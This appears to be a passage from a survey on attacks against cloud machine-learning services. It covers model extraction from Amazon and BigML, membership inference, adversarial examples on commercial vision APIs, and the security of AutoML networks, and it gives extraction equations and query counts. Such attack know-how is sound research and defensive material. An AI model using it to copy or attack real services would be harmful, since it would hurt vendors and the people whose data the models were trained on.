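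The choice of surrogate can change the share of mislabelled images by more than the difference between the vendors. In the same companion paper, the researchers attacked a neural network on their own machine using surrogates of nine designs. The target and the strength of the alteration stayed the same, but the share ranged from 43% to 76%. Amazon and Google differ by 7 points in the first row of the table.

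Adversarial training is a common defence in which the developer includes altered images in the training data. Papernot and colleagues added such images to the data they uploaded to Google, but a new attack on the retrained model still succeeded 94.2% of the time after a few rounds of queries and 100% after more. The defence requires generating new altered images throughout training, which Google's service did not allow. When the researchers did this with a neural network on their own machine, the success rate for alterations of the same size fell to 1.31%. The failure on Google was therefore not evidence that adversarial training would fail elsewhere.

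### Copying models from Amazon and BigML

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked the confidentiality of models instead of their accuracy. They wanted a high-fidelity copy, one that gives the same answer as the original on nearly all test inputs. An attacker could use such a copy to avoid paying for predictions or to prepare other attacks.

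Logistic regression is easy to copy when a service reports its confidence. For two classes, the model multiplies each of the d features of an input x by a weight, adds a constant β, and turns the sum into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Rearranging gives

w·x + β = ln(p / (1 − p))

The attacker knows x and p, so each answer gives a linear equation in the d weights and the constant. With d + 1 suitable queries, the attacker can solve for them and obtain the model. With c classes there are c(d + 1) unknowns, and Tramèr and colleagues found that c(d + 1) queries were enough.

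A decision tree has a set label and confidence value at each endpoint, instead of computing its confidence from a formula like this. The combination of label and confidence often identifies the endpoint. By changing one feature at a time and watching for a different combination, the attacker can work out the conditions on which the tree branches.

The copies gave the same answers as the originals on every input the team tested.

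| Service | Type of model | Data | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records (income) | 1,485 |
| BigML | Decision tree | Credit applications | 1,150 |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on steak preferences | 4,013 |

The digit images had 64 features and 10 classes, so the formula gives 10 × 65 = 650 queries, which is the number the team used. At Amazon's price, the attack cost 7 cents.

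The number of queries needed also depends on the configuration. For the digits, the team had switched off a default setting that sorts each numerical feature into ranges before passing it to the model. With the default on, the attacker has to find the boundaries of the ranges first. A plain two-class model with two features has only three unknowns, but copying one from Amazon took 278 queries with the default on.

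The number of queries needed to copy a model varied even more between BigML's trees. Tramèr and colleagues downloaded eight public trees from BigML and simulated the service's answers on their own computer. Copying a tree took between 1,150 and 29,609 queries, about a 26-fold difference within one vendor and one model type. These figures depend on BigML answering queries with some features missing. Without such answers, the tree that needed the most queries took 101,057.

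#### When the service returns only labels

An obvious defence is to leave out the confidence values. The attacker then has no equations to solve and has to train a copy of the model on the labels it returns. Tramèr and colleagues tested this defence on models they had trained themselves, so the figures below are not measurements of live services. The query counts are averages, except those for the trees.

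| Type of model | With confidence values | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 queries, perfect copy | 827 queries, over 99% fidelity |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 queries, perfect copy | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% fidelity |
| Small neural network | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% fidelity | 108,200 queries, about 99% fidelity |
| Decision tree | 1,150 to 29,609 queries, over 99% fidelity | Not tested |

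Removing the confidence values did not prevent copying, but copying then took roughly 20 to 100 times as many queries. For the digits, the label-only attack needed 65,000 queries, which would have cost $6.50 at Amazon's price. That amount would deter few attackers, although a vendor might notice 65,000 queries more easily than 650.

Rounding the confidence values, a milder defence, protected some types of model better than others. Rounding to three decimal places weakened the attack on multiclass logistic regression, but the attack still worked far better than it did with labels alone. For several of the decision trees, rounding to three or four places severely weakened the attack, because more leaves then had the same confidence values. A test of rounding only on BigML's trees would therefore have overstated its value for Amazon's customers.

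### Membership inference on Google and Amazon

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a model's answers reveal which records it was trained on. For example, if a hospital trains a model on patients with a particular disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person has the disease.

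Models often make more confident predictions on records from their training data. To learn how this difference appears on a particular service, the attacker uses that service to train several "shadow models" on similar data. The attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, and so can use the shadow models' outputs to train another model that predicts whether a record was in the target's training data.

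Shokri and colleagues compared Google and Amazon on 10,000 shopping records, which the models sorted into 100 styles of shopper. Half the records in the test came from the training data, so guessing whether a record did would be right 50% of the time. The widely quoted results are 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon. Shokri and colleagues call these figures accuracy in their introduction, but their detailed results show that they are median precision across the 100 classes. Precision here is the share of records flagged as training data that really were. The attack also found nearly all the training records on both services.

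Precision depends on how common training records are in the test. If the attack finds every training record, the 94% precision on Google with an even mix means that it wrongly flags about 6% of the other records. The 74% precision on Amazon means that it wrongly flags about 35%. If only one record in ten came from the training data, the same attack would have a precision of about 64% on Google and 24% on Amazon. The attack would still be more precise on Google, but a hospital could not tell from either published figure alone how reliable an attacker's guess about one of its patients would be.

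#### The role of overfitting

A model is overfitted when it performs much better on its training data than on new data from the same source. Shokri and colleagues expected overfitted models to leak more, and they compared two settings in their tests of Amazon's service.

| Service | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Gap | Median precision of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, default settings | 94.1% | 46.8% | 47.3 points | 74% |
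| Amazon, more training passes | 100% | 50.4% | 49.6 points | 84% |
| Google | 99.9% | 65.6% | 34.3 points | 94% |

Of the two Amazon models, the one with the larger gap leaked more. Google's model had the smallest gap of the three and leaked the most, so overfitting cannot be the whole explanation. Shokri and colleagues concluded that the structure and type of the model also matter. This is plausible, but they did not know what type of model Google had trained and could not test the explanation on Google's service. The comparison between the Amazon models is imperfect too, because the second setting also changed the amount of regularization, a technique for limiting overfitting.

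The data mattered at least as much as the vendor. On Google's service, the attack's overall precision was 93.5% for the 100 shopping styles, but 59.0% with the same kind of records grouped into 20 styles and 50.5% with two. For handwritten digits it was 51.7%, barely better than guessing. With fewer styles, the gap between the model's accuracy on training data and on new data was smaller. A model with fewer classes also gives the attacker less information per answer.

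Returning only labels helped here too, although Shokri and colleagues tested this on their own neural networks. For the shopping data, the attack's precision fell from 87% to 60%. Strong regularization reduced it to 54%, but the model's accuracy on new data also fell, from 66% to 63%.

### Why the vendor and the model type cannot be separated

Amazon's documentation stated that its service trained logistic regression models. The BigML models in the copying experiments were decision trees, MetaMind trained neural networks, and Google did not disclose what it used. Each vendor was therefore tested with only one type of model, or with an unknown one. Vendor and model type are confounded, meaning that they change together and the experiments cannot separate their effects.

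Suppose that a success rate is the sum of a vendor effect v, which covers everything else about the service, and a model-type effect t. The difference between Amazon and Google is then

(v_Amazon − v_Google) + (t_logistic − t_unknown)

In the attack with 800 queries and a logistic regression surrogate, this sum was about 7 points. The difference between vendors might account for all 7 points, or the difference between model types might. Amazon's service might also be otherwise more resistant, lowering the attack's success rate by 5 points while logistic regression raises it by 12. The measured rates fit all three explanations equally well, and testing more images would not change that.

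Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow attributed Amazon's high rate to its model type, logistic regression, which had proved very vulnerable in their laboratory tests. The laboratory results make this explanation likely, but they come from models that did not use Amazon's software. The team also suspected that Google used a similarly simple type of model. If so, model type would explain less of the difference between the two services' rates.

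The copying experiments are even less suitable for comparing vendors, since the data sets differed as well. Copying Amazon's digits model took 650 queries and copying BigML's credit model took 1,150, but these numbers don't show whether BigML protected its customers better. Researchers could have run a fairer test by training logistic regression on both services with the same data, since BigML also offered that model type, according to the documentation that Tramèr and colleagues reviewed. Some differences would have remained, because BigML rounded its confidence values to five decimal places while Amazon gave 16 significant digits, and the two vendors handled missing values and multiple classes differently.

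Google did not disclose which type of model its service trained, and a training service can choose the type to suit the data (see the section on automated training). If Google's service did this, its models for shopping records and for handwritten digits may have been of different types, so even the results within Google may not be a comparison of one type of model on different data.

Customers buy the whole service, including the vendor's choice of model. Someone deciding in 2016 where to upload shopping records could therefore reasonably use these results without knowing why Google's model leaked more, provided that their data resembled the test data and the settings were the same. The results do not support the broader claim that Google protected privacy less well than Amazon, and they could change as soon as either vendor switched to another type of model.

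### What the attacks established

All three teams showed that hiding a model behind a prediction interface did not protect it. The attack on Google is the clearest example. The researchers used only labels and did not know the type of model, yet it misclassified most of their altered images. Before these experiments, a vendor could have argued that outsiders lacked the information to mount such attacks. *ML-Leaks* (2018) further weakened that argument by reporting that one shadow model worked about as well for membership inference as the several that Shokri and colleagues had used.

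Tramèr and colleagues wrote that their attack on logistic regression affected all the cloud services they had investigated, including Google's and Microsoft's, although they ran live attacks only on Amazon and BigML. The algebra supports much of this claim. If a service returns precise confidence values from a logistic regression model, and the attacker knows how it encodes its inputs, the attacker can solve the same equations for the model's parameters, whoever the vendor is. Customers of an untested service can check whether it meets these conditions without knowing Amazon's results. Later extraction studies tested more vendors directly.

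Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow went further and concluded that black-box attacks of this kind threaten machine learning in general, whatever the type of model. Their live evidence came from two services and one set of handwritten digits. No comparable algebra guarantees that an adversarial example will transfer, and in their laboratory tests one set of altered images fooled the neural network less than 1% of the time.

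## Experiments on model type and automated training

In the 2016 and 2017 attacks, vendor and model type changed together, so nobody could tell which of them made a service weak. Researchers can isolate the effect of model type by training several types on their own machines, using the same data and method for each. But models trained for a security experiment may not behave like the models that other people publish and use. Automated training makes the effect of model type harder to study, because the software makes choices that may affect security and that the customer may never learn about.

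### Published models and laboratory models

In *SecurityNet*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether attacks and defences behave the same way on public models as on models that security researchers train themselves. They listed image data sets from the websites Papers with Code and Kaggle and searched for public models trained on them. Many of these models came from standard software libraries. They also looked for models released with papers at ten leading conferences. After removing duplicates, files that would not load and models that performed extremely badly, they had 910 models of 60 types, trained on 42 data sets.

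They called 665 of these "benchmark models", which developers had usually trained to be as accurate as possible. The other 245 were "security models" from research on security and privacy, mostly on adversarial examples. The team found no public target models from research on model extraction or membership inference.

The security models were less accurate than benchmark models with similar architectures (arrangements of layers and connections). Published figures from extraction and membership inference research show a similar gap. In well-known papers, models for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, averaged 69.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for the benchmark models. Zhang and colleagues think that security researchers put less effort into tuning. That is plausible, but adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images, so some of the security models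 may be less accurate by design.

#### Copying public models

To test extraction, the team gave the attacker half of the target's training images and the target's confidence values for each. The attacker then trained a standard network, ResNet-18, to copy the target by reproducing those values. The team attacked 389 benchmark models and mainly reported the copy's accuracy on the original task. Accuracy and fidelity were almost perfectly correlated across the models.

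| Data set | Average accuracy of copies divided by that of originals | Correlation between the original's accuracy and the copy's |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers, 10 classes) | 0.953 | −0.603 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 0.796 | −0.693 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | Not given | −0.873 |
| ImageNet-1k (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 0.496 | −0.844 |

The attack worked well on house numbers and badly on ImageNet, where the originals averaged 73.1% accuracy and the copies 36.3%. Within each data set, more accurate originals tended to produce less accurate copies. A copy of RegNetY-320, a network with about 145 million parameters, reached only 25.6%.

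The security models for CIFAR-10 fell into two groups. The correlation was again negative in the more accurate group, at −0.362, but it was +0.998 in the less accurate group. A team that worked only with the less accurate models would conclude that better models are easier to steal.

The choice of measure may explain part of this reversal. Many copies in the less accurate group had high fidelity, and a faithful copy also reproduces the original's mistakes. If an attack made perfect copies of two models with 70% and 85% accuracy, the copies would also score 70% and 85%, even though the attack had succeeded equally well both times.

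The low scores on ImageNet do not show that accurate models are safe from copying. Zhang and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 copies for 30 passes at a single learning rate, so their own copies may have suffered from the lack of tuning they criticize in others. An earlier study copied models that classify bird photographs more successfully. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its use of networks already trained on ImageNet for both the original and the copy. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of extraction research, found that papers often do not report whether the copy was pre-trained. Readers of those papers cannot tell whether a difference in success comes from the target or from the copy's pre-training.

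However, an attacker of a hosted service would rarely have half the training images. When the team used ImageNet photographs instead, the copies' accuracy fell by an average of 19.0% for CIFAR-10 models and 41.7% for CIFAR-100 models.

#### Membership inference and backdoor detection

Zhang and colleagues measured the success of membership inference by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the attack ranks a random training image above a random image not used in training. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, an attack based on a statistic of the confidence values had an AUC of about 0.565. An attack that trained a small neural network on those values mostly did no better than guessing. Earlier papers had reported much higher success on the same two data sets, but with models the researchers had trained themselves. Zhang and colleagues think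 the public models leaked less because they were more accurate and less overfitted.

Some public models leak more. The first attack had an AUC above 0.8 on nearly all of the public models trained on bird photographs. Laboratory models can also understate the risk. On CIFAR-10, the less accurate security models leaked less than benchmark models with a similar degree of overfitting. Because laboratory results can overstate or understate the risk, a customer cannot correct them by lowering them all.

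Minor details of an attack can matter more on larger data sets. *ML-Leaks* found that a membership inference attack worked equally well whether it used all the confidence values or only the three highest. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found that using only the three highest raised the AUC by an average of 5.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested defences against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker builds into a model and later activates with a trigger, such as a small patch on an image. A detector called Neural Cleanse flagged 20.9% of the CIFAR-10 benchmark models and 13.7% of the SVHN ones, far more than in its developers' own tests on clean models. The team assumed that the public models were clean. The supposed triggers that Neural Cleanse found support this assumption, since they covered most of the pictured object instead of a small patch.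 Two other detectors, STRIP and NEO, flagged none of the models. If the models were clean, these two raised no false alarms, but the experiment does not show whether they can detect a backdoor, because it included no models with known backdoors.

In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, a simple adversarial attack lowered the accuracy of ResNet-20, a small network, by 49 percentage points. The same attack lowered the accuracy of ResNet-1202, a much deeper network from the same family, by 16 points.

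Companies build products on public models, so these are probably a better guide to commercial services than laboratory models are. Zhang and colleagues note that Amazon's SageMaker platform had integrated some models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. But they ran all their tests on downloaded image classifiers, without a vendor's filters or query limits.

### Networks designed by software

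Neural architecture search is a form of automated training in which software designs the network. In *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021) compared networks from ten search methods with seven designed by people. They trained all 17 on the same three image data sets with the same settings. On CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from 95.1% to 97.2%.

This comparison isolates the effect of architecture much better than the live attacks could. It also avoids a problem that *NERO-Net* (2026) identifies: research on robust architectures often uses adversarial training, which makes it hard to tell how much the architecture itself contributes.

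| Attack | Measure | Result for the searched networks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples, white-box | Share of altered images that get the label the attacker chose | On CIFAR-10, over 90% for the easiest label and over 75% for the hardest; generally higher than for hand-designed networks |
| Adversarial examples, black-box | Same | Generally higher, especially for the hardest label |
| Data poisoning | Accuracy lost when part of the training data has random labels | With 20% random labels on CIFAR-100, a loss 4% greater |
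| Backdoor | Share of images with the trigger that get the attacker's label | On CIFAR-10, close to 100% for most, with under 3% of ordinary accuracy lost |
| Extraction | Cross-entropy, a measure of how far the copy's predictions are from the original's | Lower, so the copies were closer |
| Membership inference from labels only | AUC | On CIFAR-100, more than 0.05 higher on average; the hand-designed networks were close to 0.5 |

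The size of the difference depended on the attacker's choices. When the copy was a hand-designed network called DenseNet, the cross-entropy was 1.050 and 1.115 for two searched networks and 1.245 and 1.509 for two hand-designed ones. When the copy was a ResNet, there was almost no difference, with 1.259 and 1.272 for the searched networks and 1.286 and 1.288 for the hand-designed ones. For adversarial examples, larger alterations narrowed the gap because the attack then succeeded on almost every network.

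The searched networks also tended to fail on the same images. In one white-box test, the attack succeeded against seven of the ten searched networks on over 300 of 1,000 images, but against all seven hand-designed networks on fewer than ten images. The comparison is somewhat uneven because it requires success against every hand-designed network but only some of the searched ones. Even so, findings seem more likely to generalize between searched networks than between hand-designed ones.

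#### Why networks that learn quickly may be easier to attack

Pang and colleagues attribute the weakness to how the search works. Training every candidate fully would take too much computation, so the software judges candidates before training finishes. DARTS, a widely used method, approximates the result of full training with a single training step. Judging candidates early favours networks that learn quickly, and these tend to have two properties that also help an attacker.

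The first is a smooth loss. The loss is a number for how wrong the network's answers are, and training lowers it by following its gradient, the direction in which it changes fastest. If the loss is smooth, the gradient changes slowly and remains a good guide over a longer step. The second property is low gradient variance,

Var(g) = E[‖g − E[g]‖²]

where g is the gradient computed from a sample of the data. With low variance, a small sample gives nearly the same gradient as the full data. Before training, the variance was over 100 times smaller in the searched networks than in the hand-designed ones.

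An attacker who alters an image also follows a gradient, but changes the pixels instead of the network. A smooth loss makes each alteration more effective, and low variance should help a black-box attacker estimate the gradient with fewer queries. A smooth function is also easier to copy from a limited number of answers.

For poisoning, Pang and colleagues use a known result about training. With the loss ℒ, the starting parameters θ₀, the best nearby parameters θ*, the trained parameters θ and step sizes α_t,

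E[ℒ(θ) − ℒ(θ*)] ≤ (‖θ₀ − θ*‖² + σ² Σ α_t²) / Σ (2α_t − Kα_t²)

Here σ² is a limit on the gradient variance, and K is a limit on how sharply the gradient changes. Smaller values make the right-hand side smaller, so the network is likely to fit its training data more closely, including any false labels. But the formula gives only an upper limit on the remaining error, so two networks with different limits may still fit the data equally well.

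#### Testing the explanation

The searches mostly produced wide, shallow designs with several skip connections, which pass data past a layer unchanged and make training easier. To test whether these features contribute to the weakness, Pang and colleagues modified the DARTS network by deepening its repeating unit from 2 or 3 steps (the paper gives both figures) to 5, replacing its skip connections with ordinary layers, or doing both.

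| Network, on CIFAR-10 | Adversarial examples, easiest label | Adversarial examples, hardest label | Backdoor success | Membership inference (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DARTS | 100.0% | 86.7% | 99.9% | 0.562 |
| Deeper | 88.3% | 72.7% | 90.4% | 0.534 |
| No skip connections | 93.0% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 0.531 |
| Both changes | 82.0% | 65.6% | 84.2% | 0.527 |

Both changes made these attacks less successful, and the deeper network was also much harder to copy. But both changes made poisoning more damaging, even though a network that is harder to train should be slower to fit false labels. Pang and colleagues suggest that the deeper network had trouble fitting the correct labels too. If that is right, ease of training alone does not predict how much poisoning will hurt a network. The redesign may have changed more than the smoothness of the loss, and the team tested only one network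 on one data set. Their explanation is therefore more convincing for attacks that follow gradients than for poisoning.

*SecurityNet* found that more accurate models were harder to copy, but Pang's results don't fully fit that pattern. On CIFAR-10, Pang's networks designed by automated search were slightly more accurate than most of the hand-designed ones, yet easier to copy. The two teams measured the success of copying differently, but accuracy is clearly not a reliable guide to how hard a model is to copy.

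Pang and colleagues mention the automated training products of Microsoft, Google and IBM, but all ten methods they tested came from published research. A commercial product may search among other designs or train its candidates for longer. The experiment therefore gives customers a reason to test such a product, but it doesn't show how vulnerable the product is. Pang and colleagues cite another study that also found networks designed by automated search to be more vulnerable to adversarial examples. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly repeated either their full comparison or *SecurityNet*.

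### What platforms choose for their customers

Many automated services choose among existing model types instead of designing a new network. In *Complexity vs. Performance*, Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2017) studied six platforms on 119 binary classification data sets between October 2016 and February 2017. They measured only how well the models predicted, using the F-score, which combines precision with the share of positive cases found. They did not attack the models, so their scores are not evidence about security.

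| Platform | What the customer could choose | Average F-score, default settings | Average F-score, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | Nothing | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| Google | Nothing | 0.706 | 0.706 |
| Amazon | Training settings | 0.748 | 0.761 |
| BigML | Training settings and 4 model types | 0.688 | 0.789 |
| PredictionIO | Training settings and 8 model types | 0.672 | 0.828 |
| Microsoft | Training settings, 9 model types, and how to prepare and select the data | 0.655 | 0.837 |

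Yao and colleagues write that the fully automated platforms, ABM and Google, outperformed the others at default settings, but in their results Amazon did better than both. They also found that platforms with more options reached higher scores. Part of this advantage comes from the method, because they took the best test score among all the configurations they tried. Microsoft's figure comes from about 1.7 million measurements and Google's from 119, one per data set. As with the best of 392 jailbreak responses, more attempts raise the maximum even when no configuration is really better.

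Choosing the best type of model for each data set raised the F-score by an average of 14.6%, more than selecting features of the data (6.1%) or adjusting training settings (3.4%). No type was best on all the data sets, but customers did not have to try every type to get a good score. On Microsoft's platform, the best of three randomly chosen types scored on average only 5% below the best of all those tested.

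#### How the team inferred hidden choices

Google and ABM did not say which type of model they used, so Yao and colleagues inferred what they could from the services' predictions. They uploaded one artificial data set in which a straight line separated the two classes and another in which one class surrounded the other. Then they requested predictions on a grid of 10,000 points and plotted where the predicted class changed. Google's boundary was a straight line for the first data set and a circle for the second. ABM's boundary also changed shape, but its second boundary was rectangular, which suggests a tree-based model.

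To extend the test to real data, the team used models of known type to train classifiers that recognize, from a service's predictions and scores, whether its model is linear (like logistic regression) or non-linear (like a decision tree). The method worked reliably on 64 of the 119 data sets. On these, Google appeared to use a linear model 39 times and a non-linear one 25 times, while ABM appeared to use a linear model 44 times and a non-linear one 20 times. The two platforms seemed to use different model types on 15 data sets. Neither vendor confirmed the findings.

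Amazon's documentation said the service used logistic regression, yet the model's boundary for the second artificial data set was not straight. Yao and colleagues suspected an undisclosed technique. A simpler explanation may be that Amazon sorts numerical features into ranges by default, which lets logistic regression produce such a boundary. If so, even a vendor that names its model type correctly may leave out a step that changes how the model behaves.

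#### Why hidden choices matter for security

The evidence that Google switched between model types makes it more likely that the earlier attacks on its handwritten-digit and shopping-record models targeted different model types. It does not prove this, because Yao and colleagues studied only tasks with two classes.

A finding can fail to generalize even within one vendor if the service switches model types without telling customers. Suppose it builds a decision tree for one customer and a logistic regression model for another. Rounding the confidence values hindered the copying of several of Tramèr's trees much more than that of logistic regression models, so it might protect the first customer far better than the second. Adversarial examples raise the same problem, since their success in the 2016 laboratory tests varied widely with model type.

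Researchers who compare vendors could first use Yao's method to check whether the services have chosen similar models. The check is coarse, because decision trees and neural networks both count as non-linear but fail in different ways. A service may also choose a different model for another data set.

Some hidden choices matter less to an attacker. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) tested attacks that did not rely on knowing the target model's training settings. In a preliminary experiment on models trained from scratch on handwritten digits, an attack designed for this case identified about as many training records at low false positive rates as the standard attack.

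When developers adapt a model from a public pre-trained network, the choice of network may matter more than how they adapt it. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found that an attacker who had only the public network's weights could produce adversarial examples as effectively as one who also knew how the developer had adapted it. Vendors that start from the same network may therefore share weaknesses even if they make all other choices independently.

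## Adversarial images tested on four commercial vision services

Most research on adversarial images uses models that the researchers have trained or downloaded. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) checked six conclusions from that research on live image-labelling services from Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Alibaba and Baidu in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*. They attacked the vendors' ready-made models, whereas the teams of 2016 and 2017 had attacked custom-trained ones.

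There were several reasons to doubt that laboratory conclusions would hold for commercial services. A vendor's model may be much larger than a laboratory model, with an unusual design and far more training data. Many laboratory tests also use tiny images, for which a commercial service may not give a useful answer. When sent a picture of the digit zero, AWS returned "Text", "Number" and "Symbol".

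### How the experiment worked

For object recognition, the team took 20 photographs from each of ten ImageNet classes. For gender recognition, it took 100 photographs of men and 100 of women from Adience, a public collection of faces. Google is missing from the gender results because its service did not offer that task.

The team altered each of the 200 photographs in 180 ways, which gave 36,000 images per task. Each way combined a surrogate with one of nine attack algorithms. The surrogates came from three families of neural network (ResNet, VGG and Inception) and differed in depth and training. Some started from a network already trained on all of ImageNet, and some had undergone adversarial training. The team prepared every image using only a surrogate and did not use the services' answers to improve it.

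Most of the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that faint noise was visible at this limit and describe the experiment as a stress test.

### Deciding whether a service is wrong

A commercial service returns several labels from its own vocabulary, each with a confidence score. For a photograph of a baseball, AWS returned "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). Researchers who looked only at the top label would count this as a mistake. Services also use different words for the same object, and some return labels in Chinese.

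Mao and colleagues built a dictionary for each service to handle its vocabulary. They read the service's answers to the unaltered photographs and picked out by hand the labels that fitted each class. According to the team's slides, the labels accepted for "baseball" included "Baseball Bat", "Team Sport" and "Athlete", and those for "engine" included "Car" and "Van".

Because the services returned multiple labels, the team ignored any label below a confidence threshold. Google and AWS gave high scores to most of their labels, while Alibaba and Baidu gave low scores to many. The team therefore set the threshold at 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu. It aimed to remove as many doubtful labels as possible without losing much accuracy on unaltered photographs.

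Let P be a service's answer, a set of labels l with confidence scores s. Let M_c be the labels that the dictionary accepts for class c, and let σ be the threshold. Then

c matches P if there is a pair (l, s) in P with l ∈ M_c and s > σ

The team calculated two rates from this rule. The misclassification rate is the share of altered images for which the service's answer does not match the correct class. The matching rate is the share for which the answer matches the surrogate's wrong class. An image can count towards the matching rate without counting as misclassified, because the service may return both the right label and the wrong one.

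#### How the threshold and the dictionary affect a ranking

Suppose that a surrogate misclassifies an altered photograph of a keyboard as a cat, and that a service returns "cat" at 60% and "computer keyboard" at 35%. The service has misclassified the image under a 50% threshold but not under a 10% threshold, because "computer keyboard" then counts as well. If the two scores were swapped, the image would add to the matching rate only under the 10% threshold. For any set of answers, lowering the threshold can only reduce the misclassification rate and raise the matching rate.

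At a 50% threshold, Alibaba and Baidu would therefore have had the same or higher misclassification rates and the same or lower matching rates. But a common threshold would not have been fairer. The two services would have lost many correct labels at 50% because their scores run lower. A common threshold of 10% might not have been possible, since Google's service returned only labels with more than 50% confidence, according to *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (2022).

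The dictionary can also bias the results in either direction. Mao and colleagues show that leaving out acceptable labels makes the misclassification rate too high and the matching rate too low, while including overly broad labels does the opposite. They argue that the broad labels did little harm, because the matching rates were low and most of the misclassification rates were substantial. This argument is reasonable for the results as a whole but weaker for the differences between vendors, because each vendor had its own dictionary and some may have been broader than others.

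### The rankings of the four services

The team used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor contributes to a result. When the services are the only factors in the regression, each service's coefficient is its average rate over the settings with ResNet surrogates (162 of the 180), so 0.232 means 23.2%.

| Service | Misclassification rate, objects | Matching rate, objects | Women labelled as men | Men labelled as women |
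|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.232 | 0.100 | Not offered | Not offered |
| Baidu | 0.193 | 0.029 | 0.069 | 0.117 |
| AWS | 0.071 | 0.038 | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.064 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.049 |

Alibaba has the lowest misclassification rate, although the difference from AWS is not statistically significant. But its matching rate is about as high as Google's. Baidu has the second-highest misclassification rate and the lowest matching rate. In the gender task, AWS has the lowest rate in both directions, while Baidu and Alibaba swap ranks.

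The ranking depends on the attacker's goal because the two rates measure different failures. An attacker who wants to get a picture of a weapon past a filter needs the correct label to disappear. An attacker who wants a false label to trigger an action needs that label to appear, and it may not matter whether the correct one is still there. A service that returns many labels can resist the first attack well and the second badly, which may be what happened with Alibaba. The 10% threshold pushes the results in the same direction, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Baidu's service had the same threshold and showed the opposite pattern, often losing the correct label without repeating the surrogate's mistake.

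Mao and colleagues write that readers "are discouraged to compare" the services using these tasks and data sets, because the results depend on a small range of classes and a hand-made dictionary. The choice of photographs is another reason for caution. The published standard error for each service's misclassification rate is only 0.4 percentage points, but it reflects variation between settings that all used the same 200 photographs. If those photographs were a random sample, the error from the choice of photographs could be as large as √(0.232 × 0.768 / 200) ≈ 0.030 for Google, or 3 points. That could matter for the 4-point gap between Google and Baidu, but it is much too small to explain the 16-point gap between Google and AWS.

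The larger gaps also persisted when the team switched to VGG networks as surrogates in a separate test. Google's misclassification rate was again 16 points above AWS's, and Baidu's was 13 points above, compared with 12 in the main experiment. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that Google and Baidu misclassified these photographs more often than AWS did under these rules, but this does not show that AWS was more secure in general.

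The choice of service accounted for 64.5% of the variation in misclassification rates in the object task. A success rate measured on one service was therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, even with the same pictures and attack. Some of that variation may come from the dictionaries and thresholds, which also differed between services.

### Six laboratory conclusions on live services

By the team's own count, one of the six laboratory conclusions held on the live services, two held partly and three did not.

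Simple attacks transferred better than sophisticated ones on the live services, as they had in the laboratory. FGSM changes all the pixels in a single step, in the direction that most increases the surrogate's error. PGD repeats the step several times, and CW searches for the smallest change that fools the surrogate. Su and colleagues had found in the laboratory that FGSM transfers at least as well as PGD, and PGD at least as well as CW. On the live services, FGSM's misclassification rate was 7 points higher than PGD's and 12 points higher than CW's. Mao and colleagues suggest that attacks which exploit too many details of the surrogate are less likely to work elsewhere. But FGSM also makes larger changes overall than CW, which may explain much of its advantage. The team also ran CW at a setting that requires no extra confidence, and notes that an attacker might choose another.

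Liu and colleagues concluded in 2017 that untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer, transfer easily, while targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong answer, almost never do. This held only partly on the live services. Untargeted attacks succeeded 6% to 23% of the time, and the matching rates for targeted attacks, at 3% to 10%, were significantly above zero. The matching rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the dictionary includes labels as broad as "Car". A service might therefore match the target class even for an unaltered photograph, and the matching rate does not subtract such cases.

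**Allowing larger changes to each pixel increases transfer (held partly).** Researchers usually limit an alteration δ by its largest change to any pixel value, known as the L∞ norm. The L2 norm measures the overall size of the alteration:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δ_i|  ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δ_i²)

If an attacker changes one of 10,000 pixel values by 0.1, both norms are 0.1. If the attacker changes all 10,000 by 0.1, the L∞ norm is still 0.1 but the L2 norm is 10. The misclassification rate had a correlation above 0.8 with the L2 norm and at most 0.41 with the L∞ norm. After the team removed the part of the L∞ norm that was predictable from the L2 norm, the remainder's correlation with misclassification was slightly below zero.

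The team then tested this directly by randomly moving every pixel value up or down by 0.1, trying up to 1,000 patterns until one fooled the surrogate. These images produced misclassification rates of 39.1% on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Alibaba and 16.5% on AWS, higher than many of the more elaborate attacks achieved. Alibaba and AWS had been level in the main experiment but were now about 9 percentage points apart.

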